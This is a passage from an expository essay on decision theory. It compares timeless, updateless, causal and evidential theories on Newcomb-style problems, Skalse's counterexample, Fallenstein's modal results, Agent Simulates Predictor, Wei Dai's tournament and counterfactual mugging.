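Choosing at random usually protects against someone trying to guess the choice, such as a thief trying combinations on a safe. If a predictor simulated each player separately and put $100 in whichever of two boxes that player was less likely to take, every player could get a 50% chance of the money by tossing a coin, and none could do better. But in the ten-box problem, the predictor simulates a TDT agent whoever is playing and breaks ties by a known rule, so the other players know where the money is.

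However, the other agents' advantage depends on knowing the simulated agent's probabilities precisely. If the simulated agent takes box 7 with a probability of 9.9999% and the other boxes slightly more often, the money moves to box 7, and a rival needs equally precise knowledge to find it. Such a small change makes the rival's task harder but does not improve the TDT agent's chances.

### A problem for every theory

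A predictor could simulate followers of any other theory in the same way. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct such a problem for any theory whose recommendations can be computed. Call the theory XDT. One box is transparent and holds $1,000, the other is opaque, and the player must take exactly one of them. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 otherwise. The player knows all this.

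Let YDT be a rival theory that recommends something else here. There are three possibilities:

| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT's follower gets | YDT's follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the transparent box** | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| **Only the opaque box** | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Either box** | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the bottom row, YDT requires its followers to take the transparent box. A follower of XDT who takes it does equally well, but XDT also permits taking the opaque box. An agent can therefore follow XDT and still do worse than another agent.

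The argument assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. This excludes theories that permit only ratifiable options, because some problems have none. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the recipe can include those beliefs too. The recipe also produces a new problem for an amended theory such as "follow XDT, but take the opaque box in this one problem".

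In the version of the problem that the recipe produces for TDT, the TDT agent takes the transparent box. She supposes that her computation yields "opaque", concludes that the box would then be empty, and prefers $1,000 to nothing. The opaque box therefore holds $2,000, which anyone who reasons differently can collect. The version for CDT is worse for that theory, because every recommendation it could make conflicts with what its agent knows. If CDT permits only the transparent box, an agent who works this out will know that the opaque box holds $2,000 and will want to take it. If CDT permits the opaque box, she will know that it is empty and will prefer the transparent one.

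### The argument in provability logic

English descriptions of agents who reason about themselves can hide contradictions. Benja Fallenstein, who wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Soares, restated the argument in provability logic, a formal language for statements about what can be proved in arithmetic. The agent and its world are both formulas. The world's formula may refer directly to what the agent does, but the agent's formula may refer only to what is provable about the world. This restriction prevents an endless loop, and a theorem guarantees that each pairing of a decision theory with a problem has exactly one result.

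In this setting, a problem is fair if one can prove that any two agents who perform the same act get the same outcome. For any theory T, Fallenstein builds a fair problem that works as follows:

1. Compute what T would do in this very problem.
2. Compare this with what the actual agent does.
3. Give the agent the second-best outcome if the two acts are the same, and the best outcome if they differ.

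Agents that follow T always get the second-best outcome, while agents that follow a simple alternative theory get the best. So no theory that this language can express does best on every fair problem.

Fallenstein also found a positive result for modal UDT, a simplified updateless agent. This agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its acts leads to each, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. For every provably fair problem, there is some true statement such that modal UDT does as well as any agent could when it searches for proofs from the axioms of arithmetic plus that statement.

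The added statement can list which act leads to which outcome. This amounts to telling Gloria the function *f*, so the result is less surprising than it may sound. Her guarantee doesn't cover the problem built against Gloria herself, because nobody can give an agent this list for the problem built against it. If the agent knew which act led to the best outcome, it would perform that act, which would then lead only to the second-best outcome.

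*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger theorem. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival if modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. This suggests that rivals win on Fallenstein's problems because they have information that modal UDT lacks. A rival generally has to reason for longer than another agent to work out what that agent will do, and an agent that reasons for longer can be expected to do better sometimes.

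These theorems cover worlds where the outcome depends on the agent's act itself, but not every world where it depends on whether there is a proof about the act, as it might with a predictor. For example, one world could give a good outcome only if there is a proof that the agent will press a button, and another only if there is a proof that the agent will not. An agent that always presses does well in the first and one that never presses does well in the second, but no agent of the kind Fallenstein studied does well in both.

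Such an agent responds only to what is provable. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds. A proof that it behaves differently in each would therefore also prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot contain such a proof.

### Whether equal choices get equal payoffs

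At first sight, the simulated-agent problem meets Yudkowsky's standard for fairness. The predictor never examines the player, and everyone who makes the same choice gets the same amount. But his definition also covers choices that no agent of a given kind has ever made, and a defender of TDT will fill in the table like this:

| | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **TDT agent** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
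| **Anyone else** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The rows differ because a TDT agent's choice also determines what the simulated agent does, while a CDT agent's choice does not. Records of past games would not show this difference because no TDT agent ever takes both boxes, so the cell needed for the comparison is empty, as in the vaccine example.

A causal theorist will put $1,001,000 in that cell. The simulation has ended and box B is full, so on this view a TDT agent who took both boxes would get as much as anyone else. The problem would then be fair, and TDT would cost its followers $1,000. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, so the causal theorist has no reason to accept a judgment of fairness that relies on TDT.

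The causal theorist also has an advantage here that she lacked in Newcomb's problem, where Rachel could say that Irene had better options. The TDT agent cannot say this of her rivals, because the room holds $1,001,000 whichever of them is choosing. Skalse makes the same point about the transparent and opaque boxes, where the contents and the causal consequences of each act are the same for every player. One can also set up that problem without knowing which theory the player follows, and the player would get more just by taking the other box.

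The players may face different problems even though they face the same boxes. Skalse distinguishes between situations that are physically the same, those in which the agents have observed the same things, and those in which the agents have the same beliefs. Players who know which theory they follow will have different beliefs about the opaque box if their theories differ. If a fair comparison requires identical beliefs, Skalse's problem does not compare the theories fairly.

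This defence would undermine the one-boxers' own argument from wealth. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories can each predict what they will do in Newcomb's problem, so they have different beliefs about box B before they choose. The same requirement would therefore rule out comparing them, as the argument from wealth does.

Skalse also considers the reply that XDT's follower is right to take the transparent box, because agents like her get $1,000 by doing so and would get nothing if XDT recommended the opaque one. But YDT's follower is surely not wrong to take $2,000. The right choice would then depend on which theory the chooser follows. Skalse finds this peculiar and suspects it is another way of saying that the two players face different problems. A defender of TDT can accept this more easily than most, because she already thinks that an agent chooses the output of a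 computation, and the two players run different computations.

### Winning as much as possible and winning the most

Some defenders of TDT concede that it earns less than other agents on these problems but deny that it chooses badly. They distinguish between winning as much as one can and winning more than anyone else. Suppose a version of Newcomb's problem pays every CDT agent an extra billion dollars for taking part. A TDT agent cannot match that, but she should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. The simulated-agent problem is similar because no output available to her would earn more than the million she gets.

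The distinction is reasonable, but Rachel could use it too. She said that $1,000 was the most she could get, and one-boxers did not accept this as an excuse. To treat the two cases differently, a defender of TDT has to say that Rachel could have had a million dollars if her reasoning had led her to refuse the $1,000, while no conclusion would have earned the TDT agent more. This position is consistent, but it again depends on TDT's account of what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

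One variation weakens the suspicion that the problem singles out TDT by making TDT and CDT agents equally likely to be simulated. The predictor tosses a fair coin to decide which type of agent to simulate, then fills box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. The TDT agent takes only box B, which is full half the time, and averages $500,000. The CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000.

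More generally, suppose the predictor chooses in this way between a player's own theory and one other theory:

| | Other theory takes only box B | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player's theory takes only box B** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Player's theory takes both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

In this version, a player is $499,000 better off if her own theory recommends taking only box B, whatever the other theory recommends. TDT therefore has the better policy, but the CDT agent finishes slightly ahead of the TDT agent because the simulated TDT agents fill his box in half of all games, while the simulated CDT agents never fill hers. If TDT agents also took both boxes, everyone would get $1,000.

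### Agents with a small difference

A TDT agent might escape the simulated-agent problem if she could show that she is not the simulated agent. For example, two programs, Alice and Bob, could be identical except for a comment that gives the program's name and doesn't affect how it runs. If the predictor announces that it simulated Alice, she has to take only box B. But Bob can see that the simulated code differs from his own, conclude that Alice will take only box B, and take both boxes himself.

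This would be a poor strategy if it also stopped Alice and Bob from cooperating. A TDT agent normally cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an agent who reasons as she does, and she should not stop because of a trivial difference in code. Fortunately, the two situations differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs are in symmetrical positions because each faces an opponent that differs from it only by a comment. In the box problem, both programs face a simulation of Alice, which is identical to Alice's program but not to Bob's.

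The predictor can simulate Bob next time, and then Alice will earn more than he does. Each exact version of TDT has a problem on which all the other versions outscore it, so Bob's success does not solve the difficulty for TDT as a whole.

### Attempts to define fairness again

Amending the definition of fairness to exclude any problem that simulates a particular theory's followers may be impossible to apply in practice, because a predictor can run such a simulation without naming the theory, and there may be no practical way to tell that a long, obscure program is equivalent to TDT. The predictor could also pick an agent at random from a large collection of programs, or simulate whatever kind of agent it expects to be most common. If most of those agents followed TDT, a TDT agent would face much the same difficulty, even though the rules didn't mention TDT.

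Another proposal restricts what the world in a problem may contain. A decision theory takes a description of the problem and produces a strategy, which says what to do given each piece of information. The world may run that strategy any number of times, but it may not contain a copy of the theory. Under this rule, the simulated-agent problem is badly formed. Critics object that real agents are part of the world they act in. A copy of an agent's code could be hidden anywhere in that world, and the agent cannot choose a world that follows the rule.

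A more ambitious attempt defines fairness in stages. An environment is fair if payoffs depend only on the players' acts. An agent is fair if its choices depend only on how likely it thinks agents are to act in various ways in fair environments. A problem is fair if its environment is fair and all the other players are fair agents.

A definition of fairness should let other players respond to an agent's conduct in other games, but not to irrelevant facts about the agent. For example, a program called PrudentBot cooperates with a player only if it can deduce that the player will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Taking that other game into account seems legitimate. BlueEyedBot will consider cooperating only with blue-eyed agents, which is plainly unfair. MetaBlueEyedBot ignores eye color itself, but will consider cooperating only with agents who predictably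 cooperate with BlueEyedBot. A definition that looked only at conduct would therefore permit indirect discrimination by eye color.

The definition of a fair agent itself refers to fair agents, so it needs a starting point. One could rank agents by complexity and let each consider only simpler ones, but this might exclude agents that seem acceptable. An agent could also hide a prejudice in how it estimates probabilities. The definition also may not exclude the problems that prompted it. If we count the simulated TDT agent as another player, the payoffs depend only on what the two players do, and the simulated agent isn't prejudiced against anyone.

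Some people conclude that we should set fairness aside and ask which problems agents are likely to meet and which theory makes the best trade-offs among them. We then don't need to define fairness, but we give up the claim that one theory does best on a whole class of problems that we can describe in advance.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also do worse because of her own abilities, even if the problem doesn't single out her decision theory. In the problem generally known as Agent Simulates Predictor, having more computing power seems to hurt the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post by the LessWrong user orthonormal, discusses this problem. It quotes a statement of the problem by Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model.

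The boxes and payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, but the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run her whole computation, so it reasons about her instead:

1. She is powerful enough to work out the forecast before she chooses.
2. Once she knows the forecast, she will treat the contents of box B as settled and take both boxes.
3. Box B should therefore be empty.

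The agent simulates the predictor, learns that box B is empty, takes both boxes as the predictor expected, and gets $1,000. A simple program that always takes only box B is easy to predict and gets $1,000,000.

TDT seems to lead to this result because its formula conditions on everything else the agent knows. Once she has calculated the forecast, that includes the forecast, so changing her output no longer changes it. Existing formal versions of updateless agents have a similar difficulty because they still take account of facts they have calculated. To avoid it, an agent would have to be updateless about logic as well, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that.

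The predictor forecast that the agent would take both boxes by reasoning about her. If she had been an agent who ignored the forecast, or who never tried to calculate it, a competent predictor could have noticed this and filled box B. This is a reply to the argument that she is right to take both boxes because the predictor, like a rock with "two boxes" written on it, leaves box B empty whatever she does.

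One remedy is for the agent not to simulate the predictor. A person could easily decide to do this, but a theory needs a general rule for when to stop thinking, and the formal versions of UDT have none. They search for proofs until they find what they need or reach a limit. An agent can leave spare computing power unused, but she has to recognize a reason to do so before she has used it.

The problem's fairness is also debatable, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists a post on this question. If the predictor can follow only simple programs, it may fill the box for a simple one-boxer and leave it empty for a complicated one. Those two agents make the same choice but can expect different payoffs, so the problem is algorithm-dependent in Yudkowsky's sense. But the predictor considers how an agent thinks only to predict what she will do. If it also plays a long series of games and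 learns from the earlier ones, it will eventually recognize a reliable one-boxer, no matter how complicated her code is, and the problem then looks much fairer.

Bargaining can produce the same difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game in which two players each demand a share of a sum of money, say $10. If the demands total more than $10, neither player gets anything. Otherwise each gets what she demanded. Two equally capable players might settle on $5 each. But a player who knows that her opponent can predict her perfectly may demand $9. The opponent foresees this and demands $1, because demanding more would get her nothing. Her ability to predict leaves her with $4 less than an even split would. The predictor could do better if she were known to refuse such demands, but TDT does not settle which player has to adapt to the other.

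### One causal agent among timeless agents

Wei Dai described a case in which nobody simulates or studies a particular player. In its smallest version, there are two TDT agents and one CDT agent. A referee picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing. Each player's payoff is:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
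| **Cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects** | 5 | 1 |

A TDT agent who is playing has a 50% chance of facing the other TDT agent, whose choice will match hers, and a 50% chance of facing the CDT agent, who will defect whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are:

- cooperating: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5
- defecting: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

She therefore cooperates. Whenever the CDT agent plays, his opponent is a TDT agent, so he defects against a cooperator and collects 5.

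With these payoffs, a TDT agent cooperates if the chance of facing another TDT agent is more than one in three. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an opponent who is not an exact copy but makes the same choice 90% of the time. Here cooperating would be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, against 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting.

The case also raises doubts about TDT's reflective consistency. Suppose a programmer is designing the third player, and the two TDT agents can read its code but cannot change their own. If she submits a TDT agent, everyone cooperates and her program gets 3 when it plays. If she submits a CDT agent, the other two still cooperate, because 1.5 is better than 1, and her program gets 5. She should submit the CDT agent even if she follows TDT herself. If she had to play in person and could rewrite her own code, she would have the same reason to stop being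 a TDT agent.

The other two agents might discourage this by defecting whenever the third player follows CDT. Carrying out the threat would lower each one's average payoff by 0.5 when the CDT agent plays, but if the designer foresaw it, she would submit a TDT agent and everyone would get 3. Whether the threat works depends on who adapts to whom, as in the game over $10. If the designer were equally determined to submit a CDT agent, the other two would have no reason to carry out the threat.

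The consequences are worse if the population can change. Suppose agents in a large population meet at random and reproduce in proportion to their winnings, and let *t* be the share who follow TDT. While the TDT agents cooperate, they average 3*t*, and the CDT agents average 5*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 + 4*t*, which is always more. CDT agents therefore become more common until *t* falls to one third. After that, TDT agents defect too, and everyone gets 1, down from nearly 3. If the agents cared about this future, their payoffs would have to include it, and they might defect from the start to keep the CDT agents from spreading. The example therefore assumes that agents care only about the current game.

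Yudkowsky is sometimes said to have come to see Dai's case as a real issue, but his own statement is more specific. In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers one agent who follows CDT and 99 who follow logical decision theories, his name for the family that includes TDT. If everyone plays everyone else once with the payoffs above, each logical agent cooperates and gets 98 × 3 = 294, while the CDT agent defects and gets 99 × 5 = 495. If the logical agents also defected, they would get only 99 each.

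Yudkowsky points out that the comparison is uneven, because the CDT agent has 99 cooperative opponents and each of the others has 98. He corrects this by having one logical agent and one CDT agent each play against the same 98 logical agents. The CDT agent still scores higher, 490 points to 294.

He then offers two arguments against counting this in CDT's favour. One involves LDT-Prime, an agent that differs just enough from the others that its choices are not linked to theirs. It could defect against them and score as well as the CDT agent, but would still take one box in Newcomb's problem. The extra points therefore come from the lack of a link to the other players, and an agent can lack that link without following CDT.

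His other argument is that the tournament is unfair. Suppose a CDT agent and a logical agent each come across a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, a predictor bombed an orphanage if the logical agent's algorithm was going to pick up such a bill. The logical agent leaves the bill alone. The CDT agent takes it and laughs at her, since the predictor has already gone. He thinks they had the same opportunity, but in her view they didn't, because the bombing depended on her choice and not on his. Similarly, 98 opponents in the tournament will mirror whatever the logical agent does, and none will mirror the CDT agent.

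Yudkowsky grants that the orphanage example seems enough to "technically refute the general statement" that logical theories do well on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT does. On some problems that are fair by CDT's standard, a CDT agent outscores the logical agents. He adds that the tournament seems in some sense natural or realistic, which he does not say of a predictor that punishes followers of a named theory. He gives up the claim that an agent loses nothing by moving from CDT to a theory like TDT, but he does not concede that the logical agents should defect, since he thinks they would lose heavily if they did.

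## Predictions about choices the agent may never face

In Wei Dai's tournament, the CDT agent scores higher than the TDT agents because no other player mirrors his choice. Even when she is the only player, an agent can also lose money by following TDT if a predictor pays her based on what she would have done in a situation that never arises.

Suppose an employer pays a bonus to anyone who would hand in a lost wallet full of cash, and can judge this well from a short conversation. Most of the staff never find a wallet, so two of them may do the same things all year and receive different pay. This could not happen in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where players who receive different amounts took different boxes.

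The employer's scheme is not decision-determined, because the definition in *Timeless Decision Theory* covers only decisions an agent definitely faces. If an employee never finds a wallet, you can't tell from a list of her acts what she would do with one.

### Payoffs that depend on a policy

Payoffs are policy-dependent if they depend on an agent's whole policy, including the parts that cover observations she never makes. Writing π for the policy, and *f* again for a function that is the same for every agent:

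- policy-dependent: prospects = *f*(π)

Every decision-determined problem also fits this form, because the choices an agent actually faces are part of her policy. Her reasons still don't affect her payoff. Two employees who would both hand in the wallet get the same bonus, even if one is honest and the other fears the police.

Gloria's method extends easily to these problems. If she knows *f*, she can work out the prospects of every policy and adopt the best one. No rival will then have better prospects when the problem begins, though a rival may still be better off than Gloria after a particular observation.

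Real machines may face payoffs like these. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study decision processes whose rewards depend directly on the agent's policy as well as its action. They give the example of self-driving cars, which other drivers may cut off more often once they know the cars avoid risks. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns 5 units more than taking one under any given policy. But an agent that takes one box with probability *x* averages 5 + 5*x*, so it does best by always taking one box.

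A common type of learning program estimates what each act earns and comes to favour the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy such a program settles on must be ratifiable, provided the program keeps trying every act and its estimates become accurate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5, while the best policy earns 10.

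### When updating makes a difference

An agent who updates waits for an observation, revises her beliefs and then picks the best act. Usually this leads to the same choices as adopting the best policy in advance. The expected utility of a policy is

EU(policy) = sum over all observations *o* of [ P(*o*) × EU(act that the policy prescribes after *o*, given *o*) ]

Normally, her response to an observation affects only that observation's term in the sum, so she can maximize the total by choosing the best response to each observation separately. Someone who sees a grey sky can decide to take an umbrella without considering what she would have done under a blue one.

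A predictor can upset this in two ways. Her response to an observation may affect how likely she is to make it, as in transparent Newcomb, where the predictor decides what to show her based on how she would react. Her response to one observation may also affect what she receives after a different one, as in counterfactual mugging.

### A million dollars in plain sight

Gibbard and Harper proposed the problem now called Transparent Newcomb in 1978. The player first empties the opaque box and sees what was in it, then decides whether to take the $1,000 from the other box as well. The predictor has an excellent record. In their story, a million people have played, and 10,000 of them found a million dollars. All but 100 of these left the $1,000. Those who left it explain that they would not be millionaires if they were the sort of person who would take it.

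A CDT agent takes the $1,000. So does an EDT agent, because she already knows that she has the million, and leaving the $1,000 would not be evidence of anything good. The predictor foresees this, so both kinds of agent usually find the opaque box empty and get only $1,000.

Gibbard and Harper used this case to argue that the taunt "Why ain't you rich?" proves too much, because they thought it plainly absurd to leave the $1,000 at this point.

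Yudkowsky accepts that the two problems should be treated alike, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Any agent who could bind herself in advance would commit to leaving the $1,000, and any agent who could rewrite her own code would do so to make herself leave it. He infers that any reflectively consistent decision theory must recommend leaving it.

Gibbard and Harper's description leaves a gap, however, because the player sees the result of the forecast before she chooses. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that she will leave the $1,000. A contrary player could resolve to take the $1,000 if she finds a million and leave it if she finds nothing. Then every forecast will be wrong:

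| Player's policy | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves the $1,000 only if she finds a million** | forecast correct | forecast correct |
| **Takes the $1,000 only if she finds a million** | forecast wrong | forecast wrong |

The player in the top row causes a different difficulty. Either forecast would come true if the predictor made it, so her policy does not determine which one it makes. The story therefore does not fix a payoff for every kind of player, as a decision-determined problem must.

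### Drescher's simulation

Gary Drescher's version of the problem, in his book *Good and Real*, avoids this difficulty. His predictor simulates the player in a situation where she sees $1,000,000 in box B, rather than trying to forecast what she will actually do. It fills the real box if and only if the simulated player takes only that box.

The contrary player no longer causes a contradiction. In the simulation she sees a million and takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the real box empty. She then takes only the empty box, as she had resolved to. The prediction is still correct, because it was about what she would do if she saw a million.

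Drescher's point can support an argument that his version is decision-determined. As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the player's reasoning on a single set of information, and the result determines what is in the box. The predictor treats all players who would make the same choice on seeing the million the same way, and no player can leave the outcome undefined.

This argument is right if a decision-type can concern a choice the player might never face. Under the 2010 wording, though, it does not quite succeed. A player who would take both boxes on seeing a million will never see it, so the predictor has used her response to a situation she never faces. Strictly speaking, this makes Drescher's version policy-dependent.

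Another version from the same book, which Yudkowsky describes, is more demanding. The predictor fills box B only if the player would take that box alone both when it looks full and when it looks empty, and it makes a mistake 1% of the time. If a mistake means that the box is full when it should be empty, or the reverse, the four possible policies produce these results:

| If box B looks full | If box B looks empty | Simulation of a full box only, no mistakes | Both cases count, 1% mistakes |
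|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes only B** | **Takes only B** | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| **Takes only B** | **Takes both** | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| **Takes both** | **Takes only B** | $0 | $10,010 |
| **Takes both** | **Takes both** | $1,000 | $11,000 |

In the demanding version, the best policy is to take only box B even if it is visibly empty. One in a hundred players who follow this policy will get nothing, although they could have taken $1,000.

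The last column also gives a reason to choose the whole policy at once. Suppose a player expects to take both boxes whatever she sees, and considers changing only one of her two responses. Either change would lower her average, from $11,000 to $10,990 or $10,010. Changing both responses together would raise it to $990,000. An agent who considers one response at a time could therefore stay with the wrong policy even if she ignored what she had seen.

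### What timeless decision theory does with an observed effect

Yudkowsky's remark about reflectively consistent theories implies that a TDT agent should leave the $1,000. It is less clear whether she does so under his formula. In Drescher's first version, the contents of box B depend on the output of her computation, but she can also see them.

If the agent recalculates everything downstream of her output, including what she can see, then the output "take both" leads to an empty box B and $1,000, while "take only box B" leads to $1,000,000, so she takes only box B. If she instead holds fixed what she can see, she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes.

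Yudkowsky says that TDT also solves Parfit's hitchhiker. To do so, the agent must recalculate even what she can see, since by the time she pays she already knows that the driver has rescued her. The usual account of Agent Simulates Predictor relies on the other reading, in which the TDT agent treats a forecast as settled once she has worked it out.

Drescher found a variant in which the choice between these readings matters. The predictor fills box B if exactly one of two statements is true: that the player would take only box B on seeing a million, and that a certain digit of pi, too far out for her to compute, is 0. She sees the million, so she knows that exactly one is true. If she supposes that her reasoning yields "take both", she might infer that the digit must be 0 and that the million would still be there, and so take both boxes.

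That would be a poor way to reason. The digit has a 10% chance of being 0, so players who take both boxes find a million only 10% of the time and average $101,000. Players who leave the $1,000 when they see the million average at least $900,000. Yudkowsky suggested that an agent should treat facts she learns by looking at a box differently from facts she proves mathematically. When she supposes that she chooses differently, she would then also suppose that the box's contents are different, but that the digit is the same. With this change, TDT can give the answer he wants in Transparent Newcomb, but the short formula does not include the change.

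### Counterfactual mugging

The repair does not help when the agent observes something that her choice could not have affected. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes such a problem. A predictor whom the agent knows to be honest tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. It says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had not heard of this arrangement before the toss.

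| Policy | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays on tails** | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| **Refuses on tails** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the paying policy is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

After the coin lands tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains her nothing. Nesov adds details to rule out other motives. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so she cannot be paying to protect her reputation. The coin is deterministic, so she cannot be paying to benefit copies of herself in parallel worlds where it landed heads. She also did not know about the arrangement in advance, so she had no chance to sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused.

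The problem is policy-dependent because the predictor's payment on heads depends on what she would do on tails. If the coin lands heads, she never faces that decision.

Paying has a higher average payoff than refusing whenever the coin has more than about a 1% chance of landing heads. If the coin is fair and the predictor is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, its accuracy only has to be slightly better than chance, above 50.5%, for paying to have the higher average.

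A TDT agent first takes into account that the coin landed tails. She then varies the output of her computation. If the output is "pay", the predictor would have given her $10,000 on heads, but she now gives heads a probability of zero:

- paying: 1 × (−$100) + 0 × $10,000 = −$100
- refusing: 1 × $0 + 0 × $0 = $0

She therefore refuses. The coin does not depend on her output, so surgery on the output node leaves it showing tails, whereas in Transparent Newcomb she could recalculate the contents of the box.

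A UDT agent still gives each side of the coin the 50% probability it had before the toss, so she pays. Her policy is to pay $100 on tails and nothing on heads, and she uses her knowledge of how the coin landed only to look up which part applies. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats everything an agent remembers or perceives as an input, and defines the choice as what her program should output for that input.

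Sources differ on TDT's verdict. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay and UDT agents pay, but that TDT's answer "seems undefined". LessWrong's later entry on TDT says it gets the problem wrong, because a TDT agent considers the effects of her policy only in the branch of events she knows she is in. The later description fits Yudkowsky's formula better. The earlier one may reflect his discomfort, because he thought a good theory should recommend paying.

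Yudkowsky expressed this view in a 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. In his version, the predictor asks for $1,000 but would have given $1,000,000 if the coin had landed the other way, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500 before the toss. He wrote that paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to pay. But he added, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." He wanted the agent to decide as if she did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no formal way to express this. A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory.

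By Yudkowsky's own test, TDT has a defect like the one he finds in CDT. A TDT agent who heard about the offer before the toss would pay up to $4,950 for a contract that forced her to hand over the $100. Counterfactual mugging is not decision-determined, so it falls outside the class of problems TDT is meant to handle. A defender of TDT could point this out, but a causal theorist can defend CDT in the same way, because Newcomb's problem is not action-determined. Yudkowsky does not use this defense in the 2009 post, where he treats counterfactual mugging as a problem that a better theory should solve.

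### The dispute over updating

Defenders of TDT's successors usually blame updating. LessWrong's entry calls it TDT's "fundamental mistake", although the FDT paper leaves the question open.

Two of the paper's claims are hard to reconcile with an agent who updates. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents never need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot, and that they never assign negative value to information. Neither claim would be true of an FDT agent who updated in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, she would want a contract binding her to pay on tails. She would also prefer to answer the predictor's request without knowing how the coin had landed, because she would then agree to pay on tails and could expect $4,950, whereas she would expect nothing if she knew that she would see the coin first. So if these claims are meant to cover policy-dependent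 problems, FDT has to be updateless.

A commenter on Nesov's post argues for paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. The predictor tells the agent that she would have received $10,000, but it simulated her and found that she would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she were someone who pays. The commenter concludes that if she wants to be someone who pays when asked, she should do so.

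Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed tails and paying cannot bring back the chance of $10,000. Joyce's Rachel gives Irene a similar answer. A TDT agent who refuses to pay has to defend herself in much the same way, although TDT's defenders did not accept this answer from Rachel.

A third commenter offers a more familiar story. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. A woman is out when the seller calls, so her neighbour buys one for her. It loses, and he asks her for $100. Several people thought she should pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But she has reasons to pay that are missing from the original problem, because she will go on living next to him and may want him to do her such favours again. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings from someone who would not have repaid him.

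In a symmetrical version of the problem, the agent no longer seems to pay for nothing. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks her for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays on both sides gains $9,900 whatever happens, and one who always refuses gains nothing, so taking account of the other outcome leaves an agent better off for certain. However, this does not show that she must give up updating. Her reasoning on heads mirrors her reasoning on tails, just as the reasoning of two identical players matches in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a TDT agent might treat the two as one computation and pay as well.

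UDT has a difficulty of its own, which is to say what the agent believed before she observed anything. Suppose there is also a predictor with the opposite taste, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor and asks for nothing. If an agent has a probability *p* of meeting this second predictor and a probability 1 − *p* of meeting Nesov's, her policies are worth:

- paying: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
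- refusing: *p* × $10,000

Refusing is better if *p* is more than about 33%. A UDT agent who originally considered the two predictors equally likely would therefore refuse to pay Nesov's predictor, even while standing in front of it. One reply is that nobody has reason to expect the second predictor, so *p* is tiny. This is reasonable, but few people expect to meet Nesov's predictor either. An agent who updates can ignore the second predictor once she knows which one she has met, while a UDT agent needs an initial estimate of how common each kind is.

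People's intuitions about the original problem also depend on how it is presented. According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if the predictor regularly makes such offers. But then even a CDT agent may have a reason to pay, because paying now can earn her money in later rounds. People's willingness to pay in the repeated problem is therefore poor evidence about whether to pay when the offer is made only once.

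### Abby and the feeling of absurdity

For many people, the strongest reason to refuse the $100, or to take the visible $1,000, is that doing anything else seems absurd. Yudkowsky answers this objection in *Timeless Decision Theory* when he discusses Gibbard and Harper. He notes that they do not point to any bad result, since the people who leave the $1,000 are millionaires. He thinks Gibbard and Harper are reporting how the decision feels to someone who already chooses differently. He argues that we can never change theories if we accept a new one only when each of its verdicts feels right by the standards of our present one.

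Whenever Abby has exactly four options, she picks the first in alphabetical order. She has turned this habit into a principle, which she calls alphabetical dominance. When she tests it by imagining herself with four options, it always seems right. She becomes suspicious only when it conflicts with another principle she accepts, that an extra option should never leave a sensible agent worse off, because the agent can always turn it down.

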